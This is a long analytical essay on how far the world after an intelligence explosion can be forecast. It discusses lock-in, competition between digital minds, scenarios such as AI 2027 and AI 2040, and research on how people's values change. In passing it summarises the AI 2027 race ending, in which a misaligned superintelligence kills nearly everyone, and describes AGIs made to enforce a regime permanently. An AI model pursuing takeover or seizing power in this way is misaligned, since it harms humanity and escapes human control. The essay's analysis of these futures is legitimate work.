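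The argument shows that resources are useful for most goals, but not that an agent will take all it can get. An AI with a limited task might finish it and stop. Nielsen remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to run other people's lives. The people in charge might also agree not to expand. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends treaties to delay the settlement of space, which would be pointless if expansion were certain.

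It takes only one agent with open-ended goals to start a wave of expansion, and everyone else would have to stop it. Over a long enough time, this makes expansion more likely than any particular agent's preference for it would suggest.

### What competition would favour

If many agents compete, a forecaster may not need to know what each one wants. Hanson's forecasts rely mainly on this idea, and he later devoted a book to it, *The Age of Em*. Bostrom agreed that economic reasoning should predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, though he suspected there might be only one.

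Wages are the standard example. Suppose a copy of a skilled digital worker costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. Everyone who owns one has a reason to make another. The new copies compete for the same work, so pay falls until it is close to $1 and further copying brings no profit. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, describes a critique on Hanson's blog in which this process continues until the population is so large that nearly everyone has to work nearly all the time to survive.

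Selection could produce the same world without anybody calculating profits. Suppose one mind in a million belongs to a line that works harder and copies itself more, so its numbers grow 2% per period relative to everyone else's. The line will make up half the population after about 700 periods, which is seven centuries if a period is a year but less than two years if it is a day. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast minds reproduce, but doesn't need to understand any particular mind.

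Malthus made much the same forecast about people, but he was wrong about the next two centuries because farming improved and families got smaller. A defender of Hanson could answer that two centuries is only a few human generations, and that family lines that keep having many children will come to dominate if nothing stops them. That is a fair reply, but it means the forecast has no date.

The more serious difficulty is that something might stop competition. A government strong enough to limit copying could keep wages as high as it liked. Karnofsky thinks military competition is the most durable kind, but he gives several reasons why it might end. Whoever automates research first could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology within months. The great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space might be so much easier to defend than to attack that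 nobody tries to conquer one. In any of these cases, the forecaster has to go back to asking what the agents in charge want.

### Whoever sets the values

Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would have the values of its creators, unless they made a serious mistake. He dismissed the idea that any sufficiently clever being revolts against its purpose and looks for a worthier one. Some people do that, but a machine need not have a human psychology. A superintelligence could also reshape the world to suit its values much more thoroughly than any government can today.

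Bostrom concluded that the future might contain a small number of "tracks", an idea he called the track hypothesis. Each track starts from a set of values that many of the most influential people could plausibly hold when somebody builds the first superintelligence, and ends in the arrangement of matter that best serves those values. Once events are on a track, they continue to its end.

If the hypothesis is true, people can replace a question about the distant future with questions about the period just before the transition, namely who will control the first superintelligence and what they will want. Forecasters have some track record on such questions. For example, they could predict that if a single religious movement controlled the first superintelligence, its rules would still govern most people's lives long afterwards. MacAskill similarly argues that a company or government that built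 superintelligence might become something like a world government, because it would have to decide whose orders the system obeys.

But even someone who knew the track would find it hard to picture an ordinary day at the end of it, because a goal leaves most of those details open. The best means to the goal may also depend on technology that nobody has invented yet. Someone in 1900 who knew that the economy of 2000 would be very good at giving shoppers what they wanted couldn't have deduced the supermarket, let alone what it is like to work in one. If the goal is to let people live as they choose, the forecaster has to predict what they will choose once they have options that nobody has today.

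Each premise of the hypothesis is open to doubt. Bostrom's exception for serious mistakes is a large one, because developers can't yet write values into a neural network or reliably check which ones it has learned. Several superintelligences might strike a bargain that resembles no party's ideal. The people in charge may not want to maximise anything, since most people value many things at once and change their minds. MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, which could make the starting values permanent or lead by small steps to values nobody held at the start.

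### Making the choice permanent

*AGI and Lock-in*, an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that somebody could keep a society on its existing course. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if, before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has a probability worth considering.

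MacAskill retells their argument with the example of a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, and it would take four steps:

1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give the AGI power to enforce it, for example by building every military and police machine to obey the constitution.
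3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution.

Digital storage makes the third step surprisingly powerful. Suppose each copy of a rule has a 1% chance of corruption each year, and once a year a machine compares the copies and restores the majority version. A single copy lasts 100 years on average. Three copies fail only if at least two are corrupted in the same year, which happens about once in 3,400 years. Seven copies fail about once in 2.9 million years. These figures assume the copies fail independently, but a flaw in the original would be in all seven, and an attacker who could break into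 one might break into the rest.

Forethought also discusses reasons old regimes fell that have little to do with storage. Rulers died, but a digital mind need not, and MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. New generations grew up with different values, but if rulers design the next generation, they can choose its beliefs, and would hardly need to watch citizens who were certain never to rebel. Inventions upset the balance of power, but eventually there may be little left to invent. A ruler wouldn't need all of this from the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for how someone sure of staying in power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty.

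Lock-in would make the later future easier to forecast after the transition, but not before it. Suppose that two coalitions are equally likely to win control in the transition, and that power then has a 1% chance of changing hands each year. Someone who knew the winner could be only 57% confident that the same coalition would be in charge a century later, and after a thousand years the odds would be even. If lock-in reduced the yearly chance to 1 in 100,000, that person could be 99% sure who would be in charge after a thousand years. But a forecaster working before the transition would give each coalition a 50% chance at every date, with or without lock-in. MacAskill compares the process to a roulette wheel, where the ball is wildly unpredictable while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

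He expects the variance in the value of the future (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century. The typical error of a forecast is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it would shrink by only about 18%.

The usual objection to predictions of lock-in is that nothing has lasted so far, even though emperors wanted to rule forever. MacAskill's list of the causes of these failures is a good answer, since it also covers how those causes might disappear. Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the cause technology is least likely to remove, though he says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in.

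If a reloaded AGI knows only what it knew when it was stored, it will have to apply the constitution to inventions and kinds of people that it has no concepts for. If it learns about them first, what it learns may change how it reads the constitution. An AGI could probably enforce a simple rule, such as who may command the army, for a very long time, but a rule about cruelty or fairness would be much harder to hold fixed because the meaning of such words depends on the cases they are applied to.

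Finally, people may not want lock-in. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. MacAskill recommends something similar for any major institution created during the transition. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, whose founders began with interim agreements and replaced them about nine years later. Karnofsky argues that a society that keeps its options open can still choose lock-in in any later year, but may never be able to undo that choice. If such a society had even a 1% chance of choosing lock-in each decade, it would be more likely than not to do so within 700 years.

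The forecasts based on competition and on lock-in can't both describe the same society for long, because lock-in requires someone to control competition. Karnofsky also allows for a third kind of future, with neither lock-in nor predictable competition, in which important, unpredictable things keep happening. The event horizon thesis would be closest to true in that future, although the limits of physics would still apply. The table shows how well supported each kind of prediction is and what it depends on.

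| Prediction | Support | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks a proved mathematical limit | As strong as any knowledge we have | The problem and the machine are the ones in the theorem |
| Nobody signals faster than light | Very strong | Relativity holds in conditions nobody has tested |
| Nobody beats an assumed limit on computation | Weaker than it looked before October 2026 | No better method exists for a cleverer mind to find |
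| Somebody expands into space | Moderate | At least one capable agent has open-ended goals, and nobody stops it |
| Pay for digital workers falls close to the cost of running them | Moderate, with no date | Copying is cheap, and nobody limits it |
| The world comes to serve the values of whoever shapes superintelligence | Moderate in general, weak on which values | The makers can set its values, and one party wins |
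| Some institution lasts for thousands of years | Plausible but untested | Its enforcers are reliable, rivals can't attack it, and somebody wants it to last |
| What an ordinary day is like | Very weak | The forecaster knows the values, the technology and what people choose |

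## How far should detailed scenarios of life afterwards be believed?

Several writers have described ordinary life after an intelligence explosion, down to working hours and incomes, even though daily life is one of the hardest parts of that world to predict. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and how far to believe it depends partly on why its author wrote it. Some scenarios are forecasts of what will happen, or of what would happen if a stated assumption held. Others are warnings, hopes or recommendations, which readers often mistake for forecasts.

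### Copies who work and people who don't need to

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run working copies of them on computers before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He calls such a copy an "em", short for emulation. He fills in the rest by applying standard results from economics, physics, computer science and other fields to a world where employers can copy their workers.

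In that world, most ems are copies of a small number of very productive people. They live in virtual surroundings in a few dense cities, typically think roughly a thousand times faster than humans, and work for most of their waking hours at wages close to the cost of running them. A busy em may make a copy that does one task for a few hours and then ends or retires to a slower speed. Humans, who live far from the em cities, can no longer earn a living by working and rely on their investments. The whole era may last only a year or two of calendar time.

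Hanson was describing what he expected rather than what he wanted. He thought his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 10% without assuming anything. The first assumption now looks poor, because AI companies have made their progress by training neural networks, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Writing about ems still avoided the problem that stopped Vinge's story, since ems are human minds and a human author can guess what they would do.

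Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) contains almost no forecasts. He assumes that technology has reached its limits and that people have solved their political problems, and then asks what anyone would have left to do. Much of the book consists of lectures that a fictional Bostrom gives over a week while his students interrupt.

Bostrom distinguished two ways of becoming redundant. In the shallow kind, people lose their jobs and fill their time with leisure, as rich retirees already do. In the deep kind, leisure loses its practical point too. You have less reason to shop if a machine knows your taste better than you do, or to exercise if a drug would make you just as fit, and a machine might even be a better parent. Bostrom thought people could still have pleasure and rich experiences, play games whose rules forbid shortcuts, and keep promises or traditions that require their own effort. His book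 shows which activities people value partly because nothing else can do them, but it is no guide to how likely any of this is.

### Two chief executives

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 to describe what could happen if everything went right. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked, field by field, how much the extra intelligence would help and what would limit it, such as slow experiments, missing data or the law. In biology, he expected 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years. People would then be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, and perhaps live to 150. He thought people would keep their jobs for a while because the parts of the work that machines couldn't do would become more valuable. In the longer run, he expected the economy to need a new design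 but didn't claim to know what it would be. In politics, he hoped that a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI and use it to persuade other countries to join them.

The estimates vary a lot in quality. Amodei's case for faster biology rests on an account of how research works, which readers can check. His case for living to 150 is that life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. But much of the first doubling came from saving children and young adults from infections. Almost nobody dies young in rich countries now, so a second doubling would require slowing ageing, which the first didn't.

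Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "we are past the event horizon", then described life beyond it. He expected AI systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026, which that year's results in mathematics bear out, and robots that could do tasks in the physical world to arrive in 2027. He thought whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that people would find new things to do and society would be rich enough to try policies it can't afford today. In the 2030s, he wrote, people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Altman gave no model for any of these predictions. The one about families and lakes is very likely to be right if people survive and still run their own lives, but whether they will is disputed.

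Both men sell the technology they describe and benefit if the public expects it to turn out well. That is a good reason to give their arguments more weight than their confidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Two endings and a plan

The scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, and its authors did not present either as a recommendation. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy". They wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on more than a dozen tabletop exercises in which hundreds of people played out similar events. Their own median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035, later than the story's timeline.

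Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the grim ending first. In it, companies and governments keep racing, and a superintelligence that doesn't share human goals makes people rich for as long as it needs them, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. They added the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In that one, researchers slow down and regain control of their systems. Robots take over the work, people live on a basic income, and doctors can cure many diseases, but a small committee of officials and executives controls the superintelligence. They now summarise the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, so the more hopeful ending is also a warning.

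*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the same group, the AI Futures Project, recommends a different course. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, inspect each other's data centers, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, summarises life under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at AI about as capable as the top human geniuses. This AI soon takes over most white-collar jobs. By then 8% of Americans do paid work, according to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A "citizen's dividend" begins at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Scientists cure various diseases, and international inspectors monitor the special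 zones that contain the fastest-growing industry. Voters and politicians take advice from AI forecasters. Around 2040, governments give AI the final say over nuclear weapons and attempted coups, while elected leaders still make ordinary policy.

The group describes the plan as a recommendation and its effects as predictions, so *AI 2040* is mostly a long conditional forecast. The group assumes that America makes only good decisions, but has every other country act as it thinks that country really would. A reader who thinks no American government would behave so well can still accept the predictions about effects, but nobody will be able to test them unless governments adopt something like the plan.

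Some of the numbers are also very sensitive to their assumptions. The dividend rises 64-fold in two years because it is tied to computing power. If computing power grew fourfold a year rather than eightfold, the dividend in 2035 would be $400,000. Most people would find either sum astonishing, so the precise figure makes the story more vivid but adds little to the argument.

An epilogue continues into the period after superintelligence. Alexander says the team kept it out of the main text because details such as how to auction galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington. According to *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, an essay on LessWrong, the epilogue includes universal rights, sellable claims to galaxies, and a plan to give a tenth of resources to people who behaved altruistically. The essay mainly disputes whether such a division of property would be acceptable.

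Another reader asked why the negotiators in the epilogue don't have their superintelligent advisers solve the moral questions before dividing up the universe. One of the AI Futures Project authors replied that in practice people should mostly hand such questions to AI at that point. The team had written out specific solutions to sketch what an answer might look like. So the epilogue is best read as an illustration, even though the group presents the plan's effects as predictions. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* makes the broader criticism that the scenario, like most science fiction, will probably turn out to have made the world too easy for people to understand and relate to.

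### Ten claims at 80%

Suppose a scenario makes ten independent claims about daily life in 2045, each 80% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the scenario as a whole is probably false even though each claim is probably true. On average, eight of the ten will be true, and there is about a 68% chance that at least eight will be, so it makes more sense to grade scenarios claim by claim, as the AI Futures Project does with *AI 2027*, than to ask whether the whole story came true.

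The claims in a real scenario are rarely independent. For example, if machines do nearly all the work, governments become more likely to pay everyone an income. Suppose a scenario makes ten claims, the first is 80% likely, and each later one is 95% likely if all the earlier ones come true. The chance of all ten is then about 50% (0.8 × 0.95⁹). A writer can therefore keep a long story fairly credible by choosing details that follow from one another. But adding a detail can't raise the probability of the whole story, because the longer story can be true only if the shorter one is.

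People often judge as if the opposite were true, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known experiments in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, so the more detailed event seemed over three times as likely.

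Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland probably gave the second group a reason for a break in relations that the first group hadn't thought of. If so, the mistake was partly that the first group's estimate was too low. A scenario can help in the same way, by bringing a possible cause to mind. The reader should then raise the probability of the general outcome and keep the probability of the particular story below it.

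Wording also affects how often people make the error. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about heart attacks among men in a survey, 65% of people made the error when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many men out of a hundred. Someone reading *AI 2040* could try the same thing by imagining a hundred worlds in which governments adopt the plan, then estimating in how many of them most people stop working, and in how many of *those* each person receives more than a million dollars a year.

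### Aiming without a picture

One way around the problem is to leave out the details. In the essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill argued that people should aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state of society from which they could go on to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill had earlier told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that, although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

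MacAskill borrowed the idea of "primary goods" from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's provisional list for a whole society includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He also wanted society to keep many futures possible and to help people reflect on their values. This recommendation needs far fewer forecasts than *AI 2040* does, because it assumes only that these goods will be useful in most of the futures people might later choose.

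The list doesn't settle conflicts between its own items. MacAskill criticised fixing urgent problems one at a time because it gives people no way to decide whether to speed up AI for the sake of medicine and wealth or slow it down for safety. But his list includes both abundance and low risk, and he didn't rank them. He also wanted viatopia's institutions to be so stable that nobody could easily overturn them, which would close off some of the futures he wanted to keep open. Anyone writing a law based on the list would run into these conflicts almost at once.

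*Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research by one of the scenario's authors (Larsen, 2026), argues that AI proposals abstract enough to fit many futures are more likely to contain hidden difficulties, because nobody has worked through them in even one of those futures. His group's remedy is "scenario scrutiny", in which anyone who proposes a policy tries to write a detailed and plausible story of it succeeding, and sees where the story becomes hard to write.

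Plan A's time limit shows what working out a scenario in detail can reveal. Plan A estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. It then assumes that China would hide the other 1.5% and use them to train a dangerous military AI, and calculates that this project would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. So a treaty that merely stopped progress would eventually fail, and the two countries have to finish their safety research before then. Someone who had only written "the great powers should cooperate" would not have noticed the deadline. The calculation could be wrong, but it gives critics a specific figure to dispute.

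### Sets of scenarios and signs to watch for

People who read a single scenario may be tempted to treat it as the future. Business planners have long tried to avoid this by writing several. The management scholar Michael Porter recommended the method in *Competitive Advantage* (1985), where he defined a scenario as an internally consistent view of what the future might turn out to be, "not a forecast, but one possible future outcome". A firm lists its most important uncertainties, makes different assumptions about them, and works out what each set of assumptions would mean for its plans.

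Vinge defended scenarios too, although he had done more than anyone to popularise the idea of an opaque wall. His 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* described three long-term futures in which it never comes. *Signs of the Singularity*, published the next year, listed five possible routes to superhuman intelligence, including AI, brain–computer links and the internet as a whole. People who have several scenarios in mind can notice which one the news is starting to resemble.

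The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* uses scenarios in this way. The European think tank wrote five, ranging from a collapse in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can check whether a policy would hold up in all of them. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) makes assumptions more explicit by sorting ten futures according to six questions. For example, if superintelligence arrives and reliably does what its operators intend, the next question is how many such systems there are. One leads to a world state, a few lead to concentrated power, and many lead to a standoff in which each side could destroy the others. Two people who disagree about life in 2045 can use these questions to find the earliest one they answer differently.

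Readers found unstated assumptions in *AI 2040*. One pointed out that the American government never takes over the AI companies, although it has legal powers and strong political reasons to do so. Another asked why brain implants and gene editing don't transform society during a decade of rapid science. An author answered that he expected implants to raise intelligence far less than the reader did, and that he would probably have written a different scenario if he had agreed. A third reader replied with his own short scenario, in which an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method and overworked regulators let the method spread while world leaders argue about other matters.

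A useful sign must differ between scenarios and be visible early enough for people to act. Vinge named one in the 1990s. He expected that, as the singularity approached, automation would replace higher and higher levels of work until "true technological unemployment" arrived, after generations of false alarms.

Judging by the American unemployment rate, the lasting, general unemployment Vinge had in mind had not arrived by early 2026. The rate was then a little over 4%, compared with nearly 7% in 1993, when he wrote his essay. Todd also saw little effect on employment later in 2026. There were some hints of change among young workers. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. This suggests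 that starting a career may be getting harder, which is a much narrower problem than general unemployment.

Low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the main scenarios don't disagree about it yet. Kokotajlo and colleagues depicted a turbulent job market for junior programmers in late 2026, with mass unemployment still to come. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect little overall change this early, because they think institutions adopt new technology slowly. Their forecasts for employment differ more in later years. About six in ten American adults have a job today, and even in Plan A, which delays superintelligence, the share in paid work falls to 8% by the mid-2030s.

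If employment starts to fall, people will need to tell whether automation or an ordinary recession is the cause. In a recession, output usually falls along with employment. If machines are replacing workers, output should keep rising while employment falls, and wages should fall as a share of income. These signs may come too late to be much use. In the scenarios with the fastest transitions, AI takes over AI research before most other jobs, so unemployment statistics could look normal until a few months before superintelligence.

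### When scenarios agree

The table compares the scenarios on a few parts of ordinary life.

| Scenario | Offered as | Paid work | Health | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Em* | Forecast, if brain copies come first | Copies work most of the time; people live on investments | Copies have no bodies to fall ill, but their minds become less flexible | Competing firms and groups of copies |
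| *Deep Utopia* | Thought experiment | Nobody needs it | Technology can prevent illness | Set aside as solved |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Hope, with estimates | Lasts for a while, then unclear | Most disease ends; people may live to 150 | Democracies with a lead in AI |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Forecast | New jobs replace old ones | Science improves it, with few details | People, with AI widely available |
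| *AI 2027*, race ending | Forecast and warning | Machines take over | Nearly everyone dies in 2030 | A superintelligence |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Forecast and warning | Machines take over; people get a basic income | Many diseases become curable | A small committee |
| *AI 2040* | Recommendation with predicted effects | 8% of Americans by the mid-2030s | Various diseases become curable | Governments, with AI controlling the most dangerous weapons |

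The scenarios agree most about wealth and medicine, at least where people survive. They disagree most about who decides, which affects everything else in the table. In most of them, paid work also becomes rare or unnecessary for ordinary people, though not in Altman's, and Amodei leaves the question open.

Agreement among these scenarios is weaker evidence because the authors didn't reach their conclusions separately. Hanson and Bostrom both took part in the 1998 exchange about Vinge. Kokotajlo and Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, both worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean helped write both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. The Centre for Future Generations lists Kokotajlo's 2021 story among the models for its five scenarios, along with work by the oil company Shell and the UN's climate panel.

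A formula from statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. If *n* forecasts are equally good and the correlation between the errors of any two of them is *r*, averaging them is only as useful as averaging this many independent forecasts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Seven forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation between these seven scenarios, and most of them aren't pure forecasts, but their writers read one another, so together they could easily provide little more evidence than one.

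Shared surroundings can also make an assumption feel like a fact. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes arriving in San Francisco and meeting a researcher at a large AI company who calmly expected a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative. Teslo found that such views were common there, and argues that even the optimistic visions leave little room for people to govern themselves. If most people who write scenarios talk to the same few hundred people, their agreement about a handover is better evidence of what that circle believes than of what will happen.

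Agreement between scenarios counts for more when they reach it by different routes. Hanson derived the end of human wages from cheap copies of human brains and competition between employers. *AI 2040* derives it from trained AI systems under a treaty that restrains competition. The result evidently doesn't depend on which kind of machine comes first or on whether anyone restrains competition. But both scenarios assume that machines will do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people can, and most of the conclusion follows from that premise. Together they are good evidence that few people will live on wages if machines can do the work, but they add little to the evidence that machines will be able to do it.

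Detailed scenarios also agree partly because a story about ordinary life needs people whose lives readers can recognise. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, defends writing about such people by arguing that even if we can't imagine what a superintelligence would do, we can imagine what *we* would do, because people who survive and remain human "won't be all that different". That is reasonable if people do survive and remain human. But a writer can't describe a recognisable ordinary day in a future where people have died or changed beyond recognition, so such futures will always appear in detailed scenarios less often than their probability would justify.

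## Can anyone say now what people afterwards will care about?

Chapman thinks people who remain human won't be very different after the transition, which is partly a forecast of what they will want. Most scenarios depend on a similar forecast, because a writer who gives everyone an income and free time also has to decide how people will use them. Psychologists have tested an easier case by asking people to predict what they themselves will be like after ten ordinary years.

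### Predicting oneself

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the main studies, some people filled in a questionnaire as they expected to answer it in ten years, and others as they would have answered it ten years earlier. The researchers then compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. People remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted.

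Matching ages matters because personality changes less as people get older. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022), young adults remembered becoming more outgoing and more open to new experience but expected neither trait to rise further, which is roughly how those traits develop. A 35-year-old can therefore be right to expect less change than they remember. Comparing the change they expect with the change 45-year-olds remember avoids this problem.

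In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values such as success, security and pleasure. The gap between remembered and predicted change was larger for values than for personality or favourite things (standardised coefficients of 0.46, 0.14 and 0.19). It was smaller among older people but still clear among those over fifty. In a separate study of 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another would pay $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago perform now.

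Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that nobody had measured whether the predictions came true, and that people might have exaggerated how much they had already changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly answered this with an American survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the two tests gave 0.52. Memories in the French sample implied 0.51 and predictions implied 0.65, so the memories looked about right and the predictions seemed to understate change. But the two groups had answered different questionnaires, and the check didn't cover values. Jarrett also thought the concert comparison was unfair, since fans of an old favourite may have seen it many times already or disliked its later albums.

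The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler objection, which the science writer David Berreby reported. Suppose each of a person's five favourite things has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. The best prediction for each one is that it won't change, yet on average two of the five will, and the chance that at least one will is 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). Someone can therefore predict no change in any particular favourite without being biased. But Quoidbach and colleagues had also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and the gap between reported and predicted change remained, though that test again relied on memory.

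Ellenberg's point also applies to forecasts of other people's values. For each value on a long list, the best single guess may be that it will stay the same, even though at least one of those guesses is almost certainly wrong.

Later researchers followed the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three rounds of the American survey, about nine years apart. Of 2,390 adults, 36% had underestimated how much their life satisfaction would change, 38% were accurate and 26% had overestimated it. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They compared people to the elevators in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly changes although each one is always moving. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction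 and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that the direction of change also matters, since younger adults had expected too much improvement.

Both sides' numbers are compatible. People's ratings moved by 0.97 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, and they had predicted 0.82, a real but small underestimate. A less noticed result in Harris and Busseri's data is more discouraging for forecasters. People's satisfaction nine years later had a correlation of 0.52 with their satisfaction at the time of the forecast, but only 0.36 with the forecast itself. Assuming that people would stay as they were would have been a better guide than their forecasts.

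Satisfaction isn't a value, but Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, did follow people's values, along with their personalities, in 155 students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. Both groups underestimated how much they would change, mainly because they didn't foresee declines. In the first group, people whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of about 4 points out of 100, but their scores dropped by 12. People whose scores rose had predicted a rise of 8 points and gained 13. Some of this measured change is noise, since answers to the same personality questions two weeks apart correlated at only about 0.8.

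People also overestimate how stable personality is in general, not just their own. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. The respondents thought personality changed less than almost everything else. But records of 166,971 people in four countries showed that average personality traits change about as much as income, health and life satisfaction, and often more.

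People therefore probably underestimate moderately how much they will change, and expect the changes to be improvements. The Psychologist reports that the size of this illusion differs between Japanese and American samples, so it may depend partly on culture. The people studied also all kept the same kind of body and brain throughout.

### Becoming someone with other wishes

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences make this kind of self-prediction impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two effects in Paul's account. An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, which doesn't change most people's goals. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences.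 Paul's main example of both is having a first child, and she introduces the idea by imagining an offer to become a vampire.

A person deciding whether to become a vampire can't make the decision in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would like it, because they can't imagine being a vampire well enough. Even if they could, becoming a vampire would change their preferences, and it is unclear whether they should judge by their current preferences or their later ones. The happiness of existing vampires doesn't show that the person should become one, because becoming vampires may be what made them like it.

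Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about a transformative experience before having it. Elizabeth Harman argued that someone who helped to raise a much younger sibling knows a good deal about being a parent. Paul answered that parenthood might then not be transformative for that person. Amy Kind thinks parenthood differs from more familiar experiences in degree, so a person with a good imagination could work up from an evening's babysitting to imagining having a child. Harman's and Kind's objections are plausible for parenthood but much weaker for gaining a new sense, and weaker still for merging with another mind or editing one's own desires.

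But we can forecast what other people will want without knowing what it is like to be them. A shopkeeper without children can predict that new parents will buy nappies. Paul's argument undermines Chapman's method of predicting by imagining oneself in the situation, but it doesn't undermine statistical prediction. Statistical prediction, however, requires data on people who have already been through the change.

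Sarah Moss has shown how easily such statistics mislead. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief do. Someone who doesn't know which group she will be in can't rely on the 50%. Before the transition, nobody has edited their own preferences, so forecasters don't have even a misleading average and will get their first evidence only when somebody tries it.

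### Where a society's values might go

A society's values can change even if no individual's do, because new members replace old ones. Writers have proposed several processes that would determine the direction of change, and these lead to different predictions about, for example, whether people afterwards will kill animals for food.

Some philosophers expect values to converge as people learn more and reflect for longer. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and he hoped that their wishes would then largely agree. On this view, if the case against killing animals is sound, people will eventually accept it, and societies with little contact will move in the same direction and rarely turn back. The end of legal slavery seems to fit, since every country has now abolished it (Mauritania was the last,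 in 1981), but many did so under pressure from others rather than reaching the same conclusion separately.

Other evidence counts against convergence. Academic philosophers have spent more time than most people reflecting on ethics, yet a 2020 survey found them split roughly in thirds between its three main theories. The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved apart worldwide, although neighbouring countries had become more alike. This happened even though people knew far more in 2022 than in 1981. A believer in convergence can answer that forty years is too short, or that the machines will reason much better, but then no evidence from before the transition could count against the view.

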